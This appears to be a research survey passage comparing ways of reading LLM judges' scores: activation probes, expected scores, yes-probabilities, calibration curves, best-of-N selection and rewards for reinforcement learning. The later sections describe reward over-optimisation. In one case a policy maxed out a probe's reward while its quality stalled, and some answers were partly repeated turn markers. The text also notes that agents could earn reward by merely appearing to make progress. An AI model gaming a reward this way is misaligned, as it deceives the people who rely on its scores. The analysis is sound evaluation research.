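The clearest case is LLMBar, a benchmark whose worse answers look better on the surface. The verdicts of 50 judges, averaged over both orders of the answers, were right 45.6% of the time, compared with 84.6% for probes on the judges' activations. But always choosing the shorter answer would have been right about 80% of the time. After the influence of surface features was removed, the probes were still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Length therefore explains much of the gap, but apparently not all of it.

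Mukherjee and Sitaram changed the activations of 41 judges mid-run to find out what the judges use. One technique, patching, copies in activations from a run on an altered prompt. Patching began to flip the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the network, whereas applying the output step to each layer revealed the verdict only at about 91%. Middle layers can therefore hold information that determines the verdict before the output step can read it.

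Other interventions targeted known biases. Switching off a few attention heads reduced the preference for one position by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Adding a vector that represented one of these biases to the activations, a method called steering, flipped the verdict in about 67% of cases.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also removed the part of the activations that represented length. This eliminated the preference for longer answers but did not make the verdicts agree more with people's judgments. If the length bias had only been hiding a better assessment, removing it should have made the verdicts more accurate.

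These interventions show that activations influence the verdict, but not that the judge uses the information a probe finds. The depth at which patching first changed a judge's verdict was almost unrelated to how much that judge gained from a probe (correlation 0.06). Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether the judges used the preference information that the probes recovered.

Haldar and colleagues say the same about their summary features and suggest steering as the next step, citing Zhou and colleagues (2026), who steer a step-by-step verifier's activations to control how strict it is. Changing a judge's strictness could correct scores that are too low for every summary, but it wouldn't rank the summaries better. A more direct test would remove from the activations only the information the quality probe uses and check whether the judge's ratings become less accurate on new texts.

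## Which method does best on the same responses?

Girrbach and colleagues ran all four methods (the expected score, the yes-probability, written ratings and probes) on the same responses. They measured pairwise accuracy on ten sets of response pairs, and Pearson correlation on seven sets of 1–5 ratings by people or GPT-4.

Each cell below gives the average pairwise accuracy, then the average correlation. The team trained probes for only three judges, and the table shows the versions trained on GPT-4's labels.

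| Judge | Expected score | Yes-probability | Written, 1–10 | Written, 1–5 | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.72 / 0.58 | 0.80 / 0.46 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.57 | |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.75 / 0.62 | |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.64 / 0.29 | 0.78 / 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.72 / 0.55 | 0.78 / 0.48 |
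| Qwen3 32B | 0.57 / 0.16 | 0.80 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.55 | |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.71 / 0.52 | 0.80 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.59 | |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 0.00 / none | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.66 / 0.36 | 0.65 / 0.36 | 0.73 / 0.40 |

### Choosing between two responses

With Phi-4, Llama and Selene, the expected score beat the ten-level written rating on all ten sets of pairs, by 1 to 13 points and by an average of 4 to 6. Given the sizes of the sets, each average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so chance can't explain that lead. Llama's yes-probability and its written rating differ by only half a point before rounding, which could be due to chance.

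With the three Qwen judges, the expected score came last, probably because their tokenizer splits "10" into two tokens. The yes-probability beat their written ratings by four or five points. For Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B, the probes only matched the best untrained method, although they needed labelled examples. The probes helped most with Prometheus, which didn't follow the other two prompts.

The yes-probability did best where one of the answers was wrong. Each pair in JudgeBench has a correct and an incorrect answer, and RewardBench 2 mostly tests facts, maths, safety and precise instructions. The yes-probability beat the written rating on both benchmarks for all six judges that followed the prompt, by 3 to 16 points on JudgeBench and 9 to 19 on RewardBench 2. On Auto-J, which covers more general requests, the written rating did better for all six, by 1 to 5 points. This makes sense because two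 acceptable answers both deserve a "yes", even if one is clearly better.

### Matching ratings of single responses

The expected score was no longer clearly better when the task was to match ratings. For Phi-4, Llama and Selene, its average correlation was within 0.01 of the ten-level written rating's. Rounding explains how the two can have similar correlations but perform differently on pairs. Suppose a judge's expected scores have a standard deviation of two levels. Rounding them to whole numbers adds an error with a variance of about 1/12, which lowers their correlation with human ratings by about 1%. It also gives equal scores to about 14% of randomly chosen pairs.

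The yes-probability correlated less well than the written rating for every judge, mainly because its values cluster near 0 and 1. Probes also correlated less well than the written rating for Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the cross-entropy loss pushed the probes' outputs towards the same extremes. If so, the probes' lower correlation is partly due to how their scores are distributed rather than how well they separate good responses from bad ones.

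### Ranking 22 responses

In a third test, 22 models answered 1,000 prompts, and GPT-5-Mini ranked the 22 answers to each prompt without ties. These are the Spearman correlations between that ranking and each method's:

| Judge | Expected score | Yes-probability | Written, 1–10 | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.30 | |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.40 | |
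| Qwen3 14B | −0.15 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | none | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The expected score again did better than the written rating for the first three judges, with by far the largest gap for Llama. The probes did better here than on single ratings, but they were trained on responses that GPT-4 had labelled, and those responses answered prompts from the same collection.

Ties probably don't explain all of Llama's rise from 0.30 to 0.45. A judge that sorted 22 answers perfectly into groups of 7, 8 and 7 would still reach a Spearman correlation of 0.94, although its pairwise accuracy would be only 85%. Ties would lower the correlation by a third only if Llama gave most of the 22 answers the same rating. The two methods also used different prompts, which may account for some of the difference.

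### Is the comparison fair?

Only the written ratings came after feedback and used a prompt that described every level of the scale. The gains therefore reflect both a new prompt and a new way of reading the score.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested the two changes separately on RewardBench, and switching to the expected score raised accuracy more than dropping the explanation did. Most of the gain in the Girrbach experiment probably also comes from using the probabilities, though that experiment used different judges and prompts.

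The ten-level prompt mistakenly asked for an integer from 1 to 5, but the judges seem to have used the longer scale anyway. All seven were more accurate on pairs with ten levels than with five, by 1 to 3 points. A corrected prompt might have made the written ratings even more accurate.

The treatment of ties may favour the written ratings. Girrbach and colleagues broke ties between written ratings at random, but don't seem to have done this for the other methods. Prometheus's unusable scores got 0.00, whereas random tie-breaking would have given them about 0.50. If rounding made some yes-probabilities equal, those pairs probably counted as wrong.

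That could be why Selene's yes-probability got 0.47 on LFQA, the set of long answers, where its written rating got 0.74. Without LFQA, the yes-probability trails the written rating by 1.2 points on average instead of 3.8.

GPT-4 also supplied many of the labels, so a high score partly reflects agreement with GPT-4. On FLASK, a benchmark with 2,001 ratings by people and 2,001 by GPT-4, Phi-4's expected score correlated better than its written rating with GPT-4's ratings (0.51 to 0.46), but its written rating correlated better with people's (0.54 to 0.50). On pairs from MT-Bench, where people chose the better response, the expected score led by only 2 to 3 points for Phi-4, Llama and Selene. The expected score still has an advantage with human labels, but it may be smaller than the overall average suggests.

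Some of the benchmark results are probably in the wrong columns. The paper gives JudgeBench accuracies of 0.71 to 0.83 for five-level ratings, but 0.54 to 0.63 for ten-level ratings by the same judges. A shorter scale shouldn't add about 20 points. The five-level figures in the UltraFeedback column fit JudgeBench much better, because they are all within 3 points of the ten-level JudgeBench figures.

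The probe results show the same pattern, ranging from 0.79 to 0.90 under JudgeBench and from 0.57 to 0.69 under UltraFeedback. The averages are safer to use until the team publishes a correction, because they don't depend on the order of the columns.

### How do trained reward models compare?

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested four existing reward models and their own system of five probes on the same 620 JudgeBench pairs. This allows a rough comparison between the two papers:

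| Method | Models | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written rating, ten levels | Six judges, 14–72 billion parameters | 59–63% |
| Expected score | Phi-4, Llama-3.3 70B, Selene-1 70B | 65–69% |
| Yes-probability | Six judges, 14–72 billion parameters | 63–75% |
| Existing reward models | Four models, 7–8 billion parameters | 53–64% |
| Reward model with five probes | Qwen3 4B and 8B | 61–65% |

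The best result, 75%, came from the yes-probability of Qwen3 32B, which wasn't trained for judging. But that model is about four times as large as the reward models, so the table doesn't show which method is better at the same size.

RewardBench 2 appears in both papers too, but its figures aren't comparable. Girrbach and colleagues used pairs, while Wang, Wu and colleagues followed the official rules, under which the correct answer usually has to beat three wrong ones. A judge that picks the correct answer in 85% of pairs would pass only 61% of these four-answer tests if the three comparisons were independent (0.85³).

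Mukherjee and Sitaram compared probes with head-to-head verdicts on eight benchmarks, using 50 judges. Averaging the verdict over both orders of the responses raised mean accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5% without labels, and probes reached 72.1%. Nearly all of the probes' further gain came from three benchmarks on which length alone predicts the human label at least 77% of the time. Probes averaged 87.7% on those three, compared with 65.2% for order-averaged verdicts, and 62.7% on the other five, compared with 61.0%. Showing the responses in both orders is therefore worth trying before collecting labels for a probe.

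Lai and colleagues report in *Beyond the Surface* that LAGER, their method for combining layers, improved Spearman correlation for single ratings by up to 7.5% over the best alternative on FLASK, BiGGen Bench and HelpSteer. It matched or beat methods in which the judge reasons before rating.

### Which measure fits which use?

The expected score can be clearly better than the written rating on pairs but no better on single ratings, so the measure has to match how the score will be used.

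| Use | Suitable measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the better of two answers to a question | Pairwise accuracy | How much better the answer is |
| Ordering many answers to a question | Spearman correlation, calculated for each question | Whether mistakes are at the top or the bottom |
| Finding wrong answers to many questions | Share of errors found within the review budget | The order of answers outside the budget |
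| Estimating average quality | Difference between the average score and the average human rating | Errors that cancel out |
| Applying a pass mark | Share of pass or fail decisions that match people's | The size of each scoring error |
| Using the score as a probability | Calibration error | Whether the score separates good answers from bad ones |

The calibration result in the last row needs a second measure beside it. If 80% of a judge's verdicts are right, a program that reports 80% confidence in every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify the wrong ones.

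The choice of measure can also change which method does best. For Qwen on GSM8K, the probe trained by Gulati and Wunder had a slightly lower AUROC than the yes-probability but a higher average precision for finding wrong answers (0.54 compared with 0.42). Average precision gives more weight to the lowest-scored answers.

### Why a straight line can't undo bunching

Uses that depend on the level of a score, such as a pass mark, need a way to convert it to the human scale. Scaling and shifting the scores, as Girrbach and colleagues suggest, can correct scores that are too high by a constant amount, or that cover too small a range. But a linear conversion f(x) = a + bx multiplies every gap by the same number, so the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same:

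(f(x₃) − f(x₂)) / (f(x₂) − f(x₁)) = (x₃ − x₂) / (x₂ − x₁)

In this invented example, people rated four responses 1, 3, 4 and 5. The last two columns show the closest linear fits to those ratings, first from the yes-probabilities and then from their log-odds.

| Human rating | Yes-probability | Linear fit to the probability | Linear fit to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
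| 3 | 0.90 | 3.84 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 4.10 | 4.19 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 4.14 | 4.49 |

The first fit puts the top three responses within a range of 0.3, although people rated them two points apart. The log-odds spread them over about one point. A curve could fit them better, but four labelled responses are too few to determine its shape.

### Fitting a curve to human ratings

A common choice is isotonic regression, which finds the rising or level curve with the smallest squared error. It sorts the labelled responses by the judge's score. Wherever a response's human rating is higher than the next one's, it replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until the ratings never fall. For example, ratings of 2, 4, 3 and 5 become 2, 3.5, 3.5 and 5.

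The average stays at 3.5, so the curve removes any overall bias on the labelled responses. The curve never reverses the judge's order, but it can create ties, as with the two middle responses here. The original score is therefore better for choosing between answers, and the converted score is better for reporting quality.

The best type of correction depends on the number of labelled responses. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a linear correction with a flexible neural network for ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. With 100 labelled responses, the linear correction matched the distribution of human scores better, and the two had similar errors on individual responses. With 1,500, the neural network was better on every measure.

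*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recommends Platt scaling as a default for converting scores to probabilities. Platt scaling passes a linear function of the score through the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into probabilities, so it only has to learn two numbers. Isotonic regression overfitted in the paper's tests when the scores took only a few distinct values, and it could also overfit with written ratings.

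A curve that uses only the judge's score can't correct the judge's preference for long answers, because two answers with the same score always get the same result. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) instead predicts the human rating from both the judge's score and the response's length, then applies isotonic regression to the prediction. Including length made the rankings more accurate.

### Why converted scores cover a smaller range

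In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three judge models rated diagnoses more strictly than panels of medical experts did. The researchers fitted isotonic curves using 300 expert scores for diagnoses by language models and 30 for diagnoses by hospital staff. This removed the average difference from the experts' scores but compressed the range, because the curves raised low scores while the maximum stayed at 5.

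Compression also happens without a maximum score. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average human rating of all responses with the same judge score. If the judge's scores are linearly related to human ratings with correlation r, the standard deviation of these predictions is only r times that of the human ratings.

Suppose human ratings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and r is 0.6, similar to the best averages in the Girrbach experiment. People rate 16% of responses at 4.5 or higher, but only 5% of the converted scores reach that level. A pass mark of 4.5 would therefore reject most of the responses that people would pass, even though the average converted score matches the average human rating.

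*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports this problem with ratings by workers. Isotonic regression reduced the average bias to at most 0.003, but the estimated share of ratings at 7 or above was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Directly predicting the probability of a rating of at least 7 reduced the error in the overall share to 0.1 points or less. Using the same constant for every response, with no judge, worked about as well, so getting the overall share right doesn't show that a judge can tell which responses should pass.

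Quantile matching keeps the full range of ratings. It converts the judge's 90th-percentile score to the 90th-percentile human rating, and does the same at every other percentile. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adapts this method to judges, using a small labelled set. In the example above, 16% of converted scores would reach 4.5, as they should. But the average squared error would rise from 1 − r² = 0.64 to 2(1 − r) = 0.80, because the method spreads the scores out even when the judge's scores are unreliable. Quantile matching is therefore better for estimating how many responses are excellent, while isotonic regression is better for estimating how good one response is.

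### Whose ratings, and on which responses?

A conversion also depends on who supplied the ratings. Experts and crowd workers both rated the news summaries that Haldar and colleagues used, and the two groups agreed on fluency less than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha of −0.39). A curve fitted to one group's ratings would therefore give misleading scores for the other.

When people disagree about a response, a single score also doesn't show how much they disagree. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) describes a method that corrects a judge's distribution of scores to match the spread of individual human ratings. The method predicts the correction from the judge's activations and original score logits, then applies it at one layer without changing the judge's weights. Among the tested methods that leave the weights unchanged, its scores also correlated best with average human ratings.

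A conversion can stop working when the responses change. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a judge's verdict was right, and compared them with the confidence the judge stated in words. They used expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and actual accuracy. A lower value is better. These are the ranges for six judges:

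| Test set | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, same source as the training data | 0.07–0.21 | 0.02–0.08 |
| JudgeBench | 0.11–0.26 | 0.05–0.14 |
| RewardBench | 0.01–0.08 | 0.07–0.19 |

For all six judges, the probes were better calibrated on the first two sets but worse on RewardBench. RewardBench is easier, so the judges were right more often than the probes predicted, and the judges' own confidence, which is usually too high, was about right. Checking whether an old conversion still fits requires a new set of labelled responses.

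## What happens when the ratings select answers or train a model?

The experiments so far mostly tested judges on responses already collected. Selecting responses by their scores, or training a model to score higher, is a harder test because it favours responses with unusually high scores. Those responses tend to be better, but the judge also tends to overrate them.

### Why the top score is too high

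In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to the same question, a judge scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score S is the answer's true quality Q plus an independent error E:

S = Q + E

If quality Q and error E both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the top score averages 1.64 among five answers and 3.43 among 80, and half of each average is error. The chosen answers still improve as N grows, with an average quality of 0.82 for five and 1.72 for 80, but a perfect judge would choose answers averaging 1.16 and 2.43. Because the winning score overstates the winner's quality, estimating the quality of the chosen answers requires a new rating from a different judge or from people.

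Picking the top-rated answer from more candidates can make the result worse. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are wrong but convincing enough to get the top score. A set of five answers includes at least one of these about 10% of the time, and a set of 80 does about 80% of the time. If the model is usually right, picking one answer at random would then work better than picking the top-rated of 80.

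Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, saw a decline of this kind. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters wrote 80 answers to each of 120 competition maths problems, and the team compared several rules for choosing one. The ceiling is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 80. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how much of the possible gain each rule recovered:

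share recovered = (accuracy of chosen answers − average accuracy) / (ceiling − average accuracy)

| Rule for choosing an answer | Accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Any single answer (average) | 75.6% | 0% |
| Highest average log-probability per token | 65.8% | −60% |
| Highest total log-probability | 77.5% | 12% |
| Most common answer | 78.3% | 17% |
| Checker that sees the correct answer | 89.2% | 84% |
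| Perfect choice (ceiling) | 91.7% | 100% |

Selecting by average log-probability picks the answer whose tokens were most predictable to the model. Predictability is a property of the model's own writing rather than a judge's rating, so expected scores won't necessarily fail in the same way.

The ceiling can be too high when guessing is easy. On SuperGPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, 45.0% of gpt-oss-20b's answers at its high reasoning setting were correct on average, but 81.9% of questions had at least one correct answer among 80. Eighty random guesses at a question with ten options would almost always include the right one.

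### How much of the possible gain can a judge recover?

Kwok and colleagues used expected scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between attempts by stronger models. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 made five attempts per task, and 83.1% of the attempts succeeded. The chosen attempts succeeded in 86.5% of tasks. Choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would have raised this to 92.1%, so the scores achieved about 38% of the possible gain, or three more solved tasks out of a possible eight.

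On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each attempted every issue once. Selection raised the success rate from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%. Perfect selection would have reached 84.4%, so this was about 25% of the possible gain. But the average is an easy baseline to beat when the candidates come from different models. Always using Claude Opus 4.5 would have solved 76.8% without a judge, only seven issues fewer than selection.

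On MedAgentBench, which tests agents on medical records, choosing from five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised success from 70.2% to 73.3%. All three benchmarks check the outcome independently of the judge, so the gains aren't just higher ratings. But the gains are measured against no selection, so they don't show how much worse selection by written ratings would have done.

Because this judge compares two attempts at a time, the number of comparisons grows quickly. Comparing every pair among 20 attempts takes 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduce this by first arranging the attempts in a random ring and comparing only neighbours. Each attempt appears once in the first position and once in the second, so a preference for one position cancels out on average. The program then compares every attempt with the k leaders from the ring. The total is

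N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

which is 74 comparisons for 20 attempts and three leaders.

### Rating answers without the answer key

Hariri and colleagues adapted this judge to rate one answer at a time. Qwen3.6 received a maths problem and an answer, and graded the answer on a 20-letter scale for understanding of the problem, reasoning and support for the conclusion. The final score was the average of the three expected scores. On 104,160 answers to 186 competition problems, this score reached an AUROC of 0.871. CompassVerifier-3B, a much smaller checker that is given the correct answer, reached 0.983.

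The judge was less accurate on answers by Qwen3.6 (AUROC 0.744) than on those by gpt-oss-20b (0.876), possibly because it was rating its own model's mistakes. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) proposes that a judge without a reference answer has to solve the problem itself and check whether the answers agree. A judge that solves 70% of four-option questions, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other three options, would accept a correct answer 70% of the time and a particular wrong one 10% of the time. If it solved only 25%, it would accept both equally often, so its verdict would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

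That calculation assumes the judge's mistakes are independent of the writer's. A model that judges its own answer may repeat the mistake and accept the wrong answer much more often. This hypothesis applies only to questions with a single answer, where the judge has no scoring guide or outside evidence and can't rely on a quick check such as testing the units.

Unfinished answers are another plausible explanation for the gap. About 16% of gpt-oss-20b's answers at the high reasoning setting reached the length limit. Many of those were probably unfinished and therefore easy to recognise as wrong, which would raise the model's AUROC.

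A lower AUROC didn't lead to worse selection either. This table shows what happened when the judge chose one of 80 answers to each of the 186 problems:

| Model that wrote the answers | Ceiling | Chosen by expected score | Problems with a correct answer that the judge missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 94.6% | 86.6% | 15 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 72.6% | 58.1% | 27 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 91.9% | 75.8% | 30 |
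| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 93.5% | 81.7% | 22 |

Whether selection picks a correct answer depends only on how the ratings rank answers to the same problem and how many of those answers are correct. If 75 of 80 answers are correct, even poor ratings will usually select a correct one.

### What a graded score adds in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those with high rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each question and compares each reward r with the others in the group. Its standard form calculates an advantage:

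Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of r) / standard deviation of r

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, because all the rewards are the same. Such groups are common early in training and on hard questions.

A graded score can separate wrong answers by the quality of their reasoning. Kwok and colleagues add β times the judge's score to the usual rewards for correctness and format. Suppose four wrong answers have the same format and get judge scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, so the model learns to reason more as it did in the fourth answer.

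When every answer in a group is wrong, β cancels out in the standard form of GRPO because it multiplies both the reward differences and the standard deviation that divides them. A small β therefore limits the judge's influence when some answers are correct, but the judge's errors affect training at full strength when all are wrong.

With this reward, Qwen3-8B needed about 10% fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH. The gain was larger on a robot task with a bottle of ketchup, where Kwok and colleagues added a progress score at every step. Training without the score took about 1.8 times as many steps to reach the same success rate, and the final success rate was 0.76 with the score and 0.69 without it. These figures are averages over three training runs on MATH and five on the robot task.

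Both experiments kept the reward for actual success, which limits what a model can gain just by raising the judge's score. Using a progress score alone would be riskier, because an agent could earn some reward by appearing to make progress. On Terminal-Bench, the judge's score rose with the number of steps in both failed attempts (Spearman correlation 0.77) and successful ones (0.85).

### Training a model on a probe's score

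*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests what happens when a probe supplies the whole reward. Each science question comes with a list of weighted criteria, such as giving the correct formula. For each criterion j, the probe estimates the probability pⱼ that the answer satisfies it, and the reward is the weighted average:

R = Σⱼ |wⱼ| pⱼ / Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Some criteria describe mistakes and have negative weights. The prompt rewords these criteria so that avoiding the mistake satisfies them, which is why the formula uses the absolute values of the weights.

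Xie and colleagues fitted the probes to GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 answers, which cost about $2.43. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 questions, with four answers per question, and had GPT-4o score the trained models on 100 other questions. For three of the runs, they also checked the judge's rewards on 32 answers per run at the same point in training.

| Source of the reward | GPT-4o's score after training | Average reward |
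|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.232 | |
| Probe on Qwen3 0.6B | 0.562 | |
| Probe on Qwen3 1.7B | 0.643 | 0.911 |
| Probe on Qwen3 4B | 0.588 | |
| Probe on Qwen3 8B | 0.506 | 1.000 |
| Written verdicts from Qwen3 8B | 0.594 | 0.706 |

Every reward improved the model considerably. The probe on the 1.7B judge did best and took 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25.0 for the written verdicts. Its lead over the written verdicts could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.573–0.708 for the probe and 0.523–0.662 for the verdicts) and each reward had only one training run.

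Xie and colleagues did not use yes-probabilities as rewards, but they did compare them with probes on fixed answers. With the 8B judge, the two were almost equally accurate on general requests, at 0.907 and 0.914, but the probe was better on science answers, with an F1 score of 0.864 compared with 0.756. The probe's cut-off between yes and no came from labelled data, while the yes-probability used 0.5, so tuning the yes-probability's cut-off might have narrowed the gap on science answers.

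GPT-4o isn't an independent measure of quality here, since the probes learned from its verdicts. Two other checks support a real improvement. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the model trained with the 1.7B probe on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained model on six. The trained model also scored 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with an answer key, up from 33.5% before training. Neither check compares the probe with the written verdicts.

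### Can the reward rise while quality stalls?

The result for the 8B probe looks like over-optimisation, in which a model learns to score highly without improving as much in quality. The probe gave the sampled answers an average reward of 1.000, while GPT-4o scored the trained model at 0.506. GPT-4o gave zero to one of the model's answers, which consisted partly of repeated markers for the assistant's turn.

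Tests on fixed answers would not have predicted this. The 8B probe was more accurate than the 1.7B probe in those tests, with F1 scores of 0.864 and 0.835. Training then produced answers unlike the ones the probe had learned from.

Xie and colleagues point out that the 8B probe's rewards had become too similar to be useful. All four rewards were above 0.95 in every sampled group, and their average standard deviation was 0.0005. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify such tiny differences, so the model may have been learning from noise. Converting the rewards to log-odds would spread them out, but that helps only if the remaining differences reflect quality.

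This evidence is limited because the rewards and GPT-4o's scores come from different questions, and both were measured at a single point in training. They show a large gap between reward and measured quality, but not whether quality had peaked earlier.

None of the experiments above trains a model on an expected score or yes-probability alone while measuring quality independently, so it is still unknown how quickly those scores would stop reflecting quality if used as rewards.

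### Filtering training data and routing questions

Ratings can also determine which examples a model learns from. Li and colleagues used probes on Qwen3-1.7B to filter solutions written by Llama-3-8B, then trained Llama-2-7B on the ones they kept. Five probes each marked a solution as good or bad on one aspect, and the solution's score was the number of "good" marks, from 0 to 5. The team ranked the solutions by this score and trained on the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on.

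Filtering with the probes worked about as well as filtering with DeepSeek-V3, the large model that had supplied the probes' labels. Both usually beat random samples of the same size, though random samples sometimes did as well at intermediate sizes. As the training set grew, the student's performance rose, fell as worse solutions were included, and rose again once there was much more data. Since the three benchmarks have answer keys, it would also be useful to compare these filters with keeping only the solutions that have correct final answers.

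Girrbach and colleagues also apply their ratings to routing, which sends each question to the model likely to answer it best. The case for the ratings is weaker here than in best-of-N selection, because a router must predict each model's score from the question alone, before any model has answered. This adds prediction error to the judge's error. Routing also gains little over always using one model if that model is best on most questions.

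### Do the judge's biases carry over?

Reading the probabilities doesn't remove a bias that is already in them, and it can give a small bias more influence. Suppose a judge's expected score is 0.1 levels higher for the longer of two equally good answers. The written ratings will usually tie, and breaking those ties at random will select the longer answer about half the time, while picking the answer with the higher expected score will select it every time.

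Probes can learn a preference for length or style from their labels, as the results on RewardBench 2 and LLMBar suggest. RM-Bench is a better test of this because it presents every correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. The five-probe system by Wang, Wu and colleagues scored 73.0% on RM-Bench with both sizes of Qwen3 model, while the same models scored 67.1% and 70.6% when prompted as judges.

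That overall figure doesn't show how much style bias remains. A judge that was always right when the styles matched, but otherwise always chose the more elaborate answer, would still score 67%. Accuracy on the comparisons where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style would show the bias much more clearly.

A judge's preference for its own model's text matters most when the candidates come from different models, as in the SWE-Bench experiment, where a Gemini judge chose between attempts by Gemini, Claude and MiniMax models. One could test whether the judge favoured Gemini models by counting how often it chose a failed attempt by each model when another attempt had succeeded. None of these selection experiments isolates that preference, and none compares the length bias of a judge's written ratings with that of its expected scores.

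If a model is trained on its own ratings, the training can also change how it rates answers. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes a test for image generators that learn from their own scores. The test uses 300 prompts prepared before training, each with one image representation that fits the prompt and one that doesn't. The model scores the same set throughout training, and a falling AUROC shows that it has become worse at telling the two apart. A separate judge with frozen weights will always get the same result on this test, even if the model in training has learned to produce bad answers that the judge rates highly. Detecting that requires collecting new answers from the trained model and having people or an independent check rate them.
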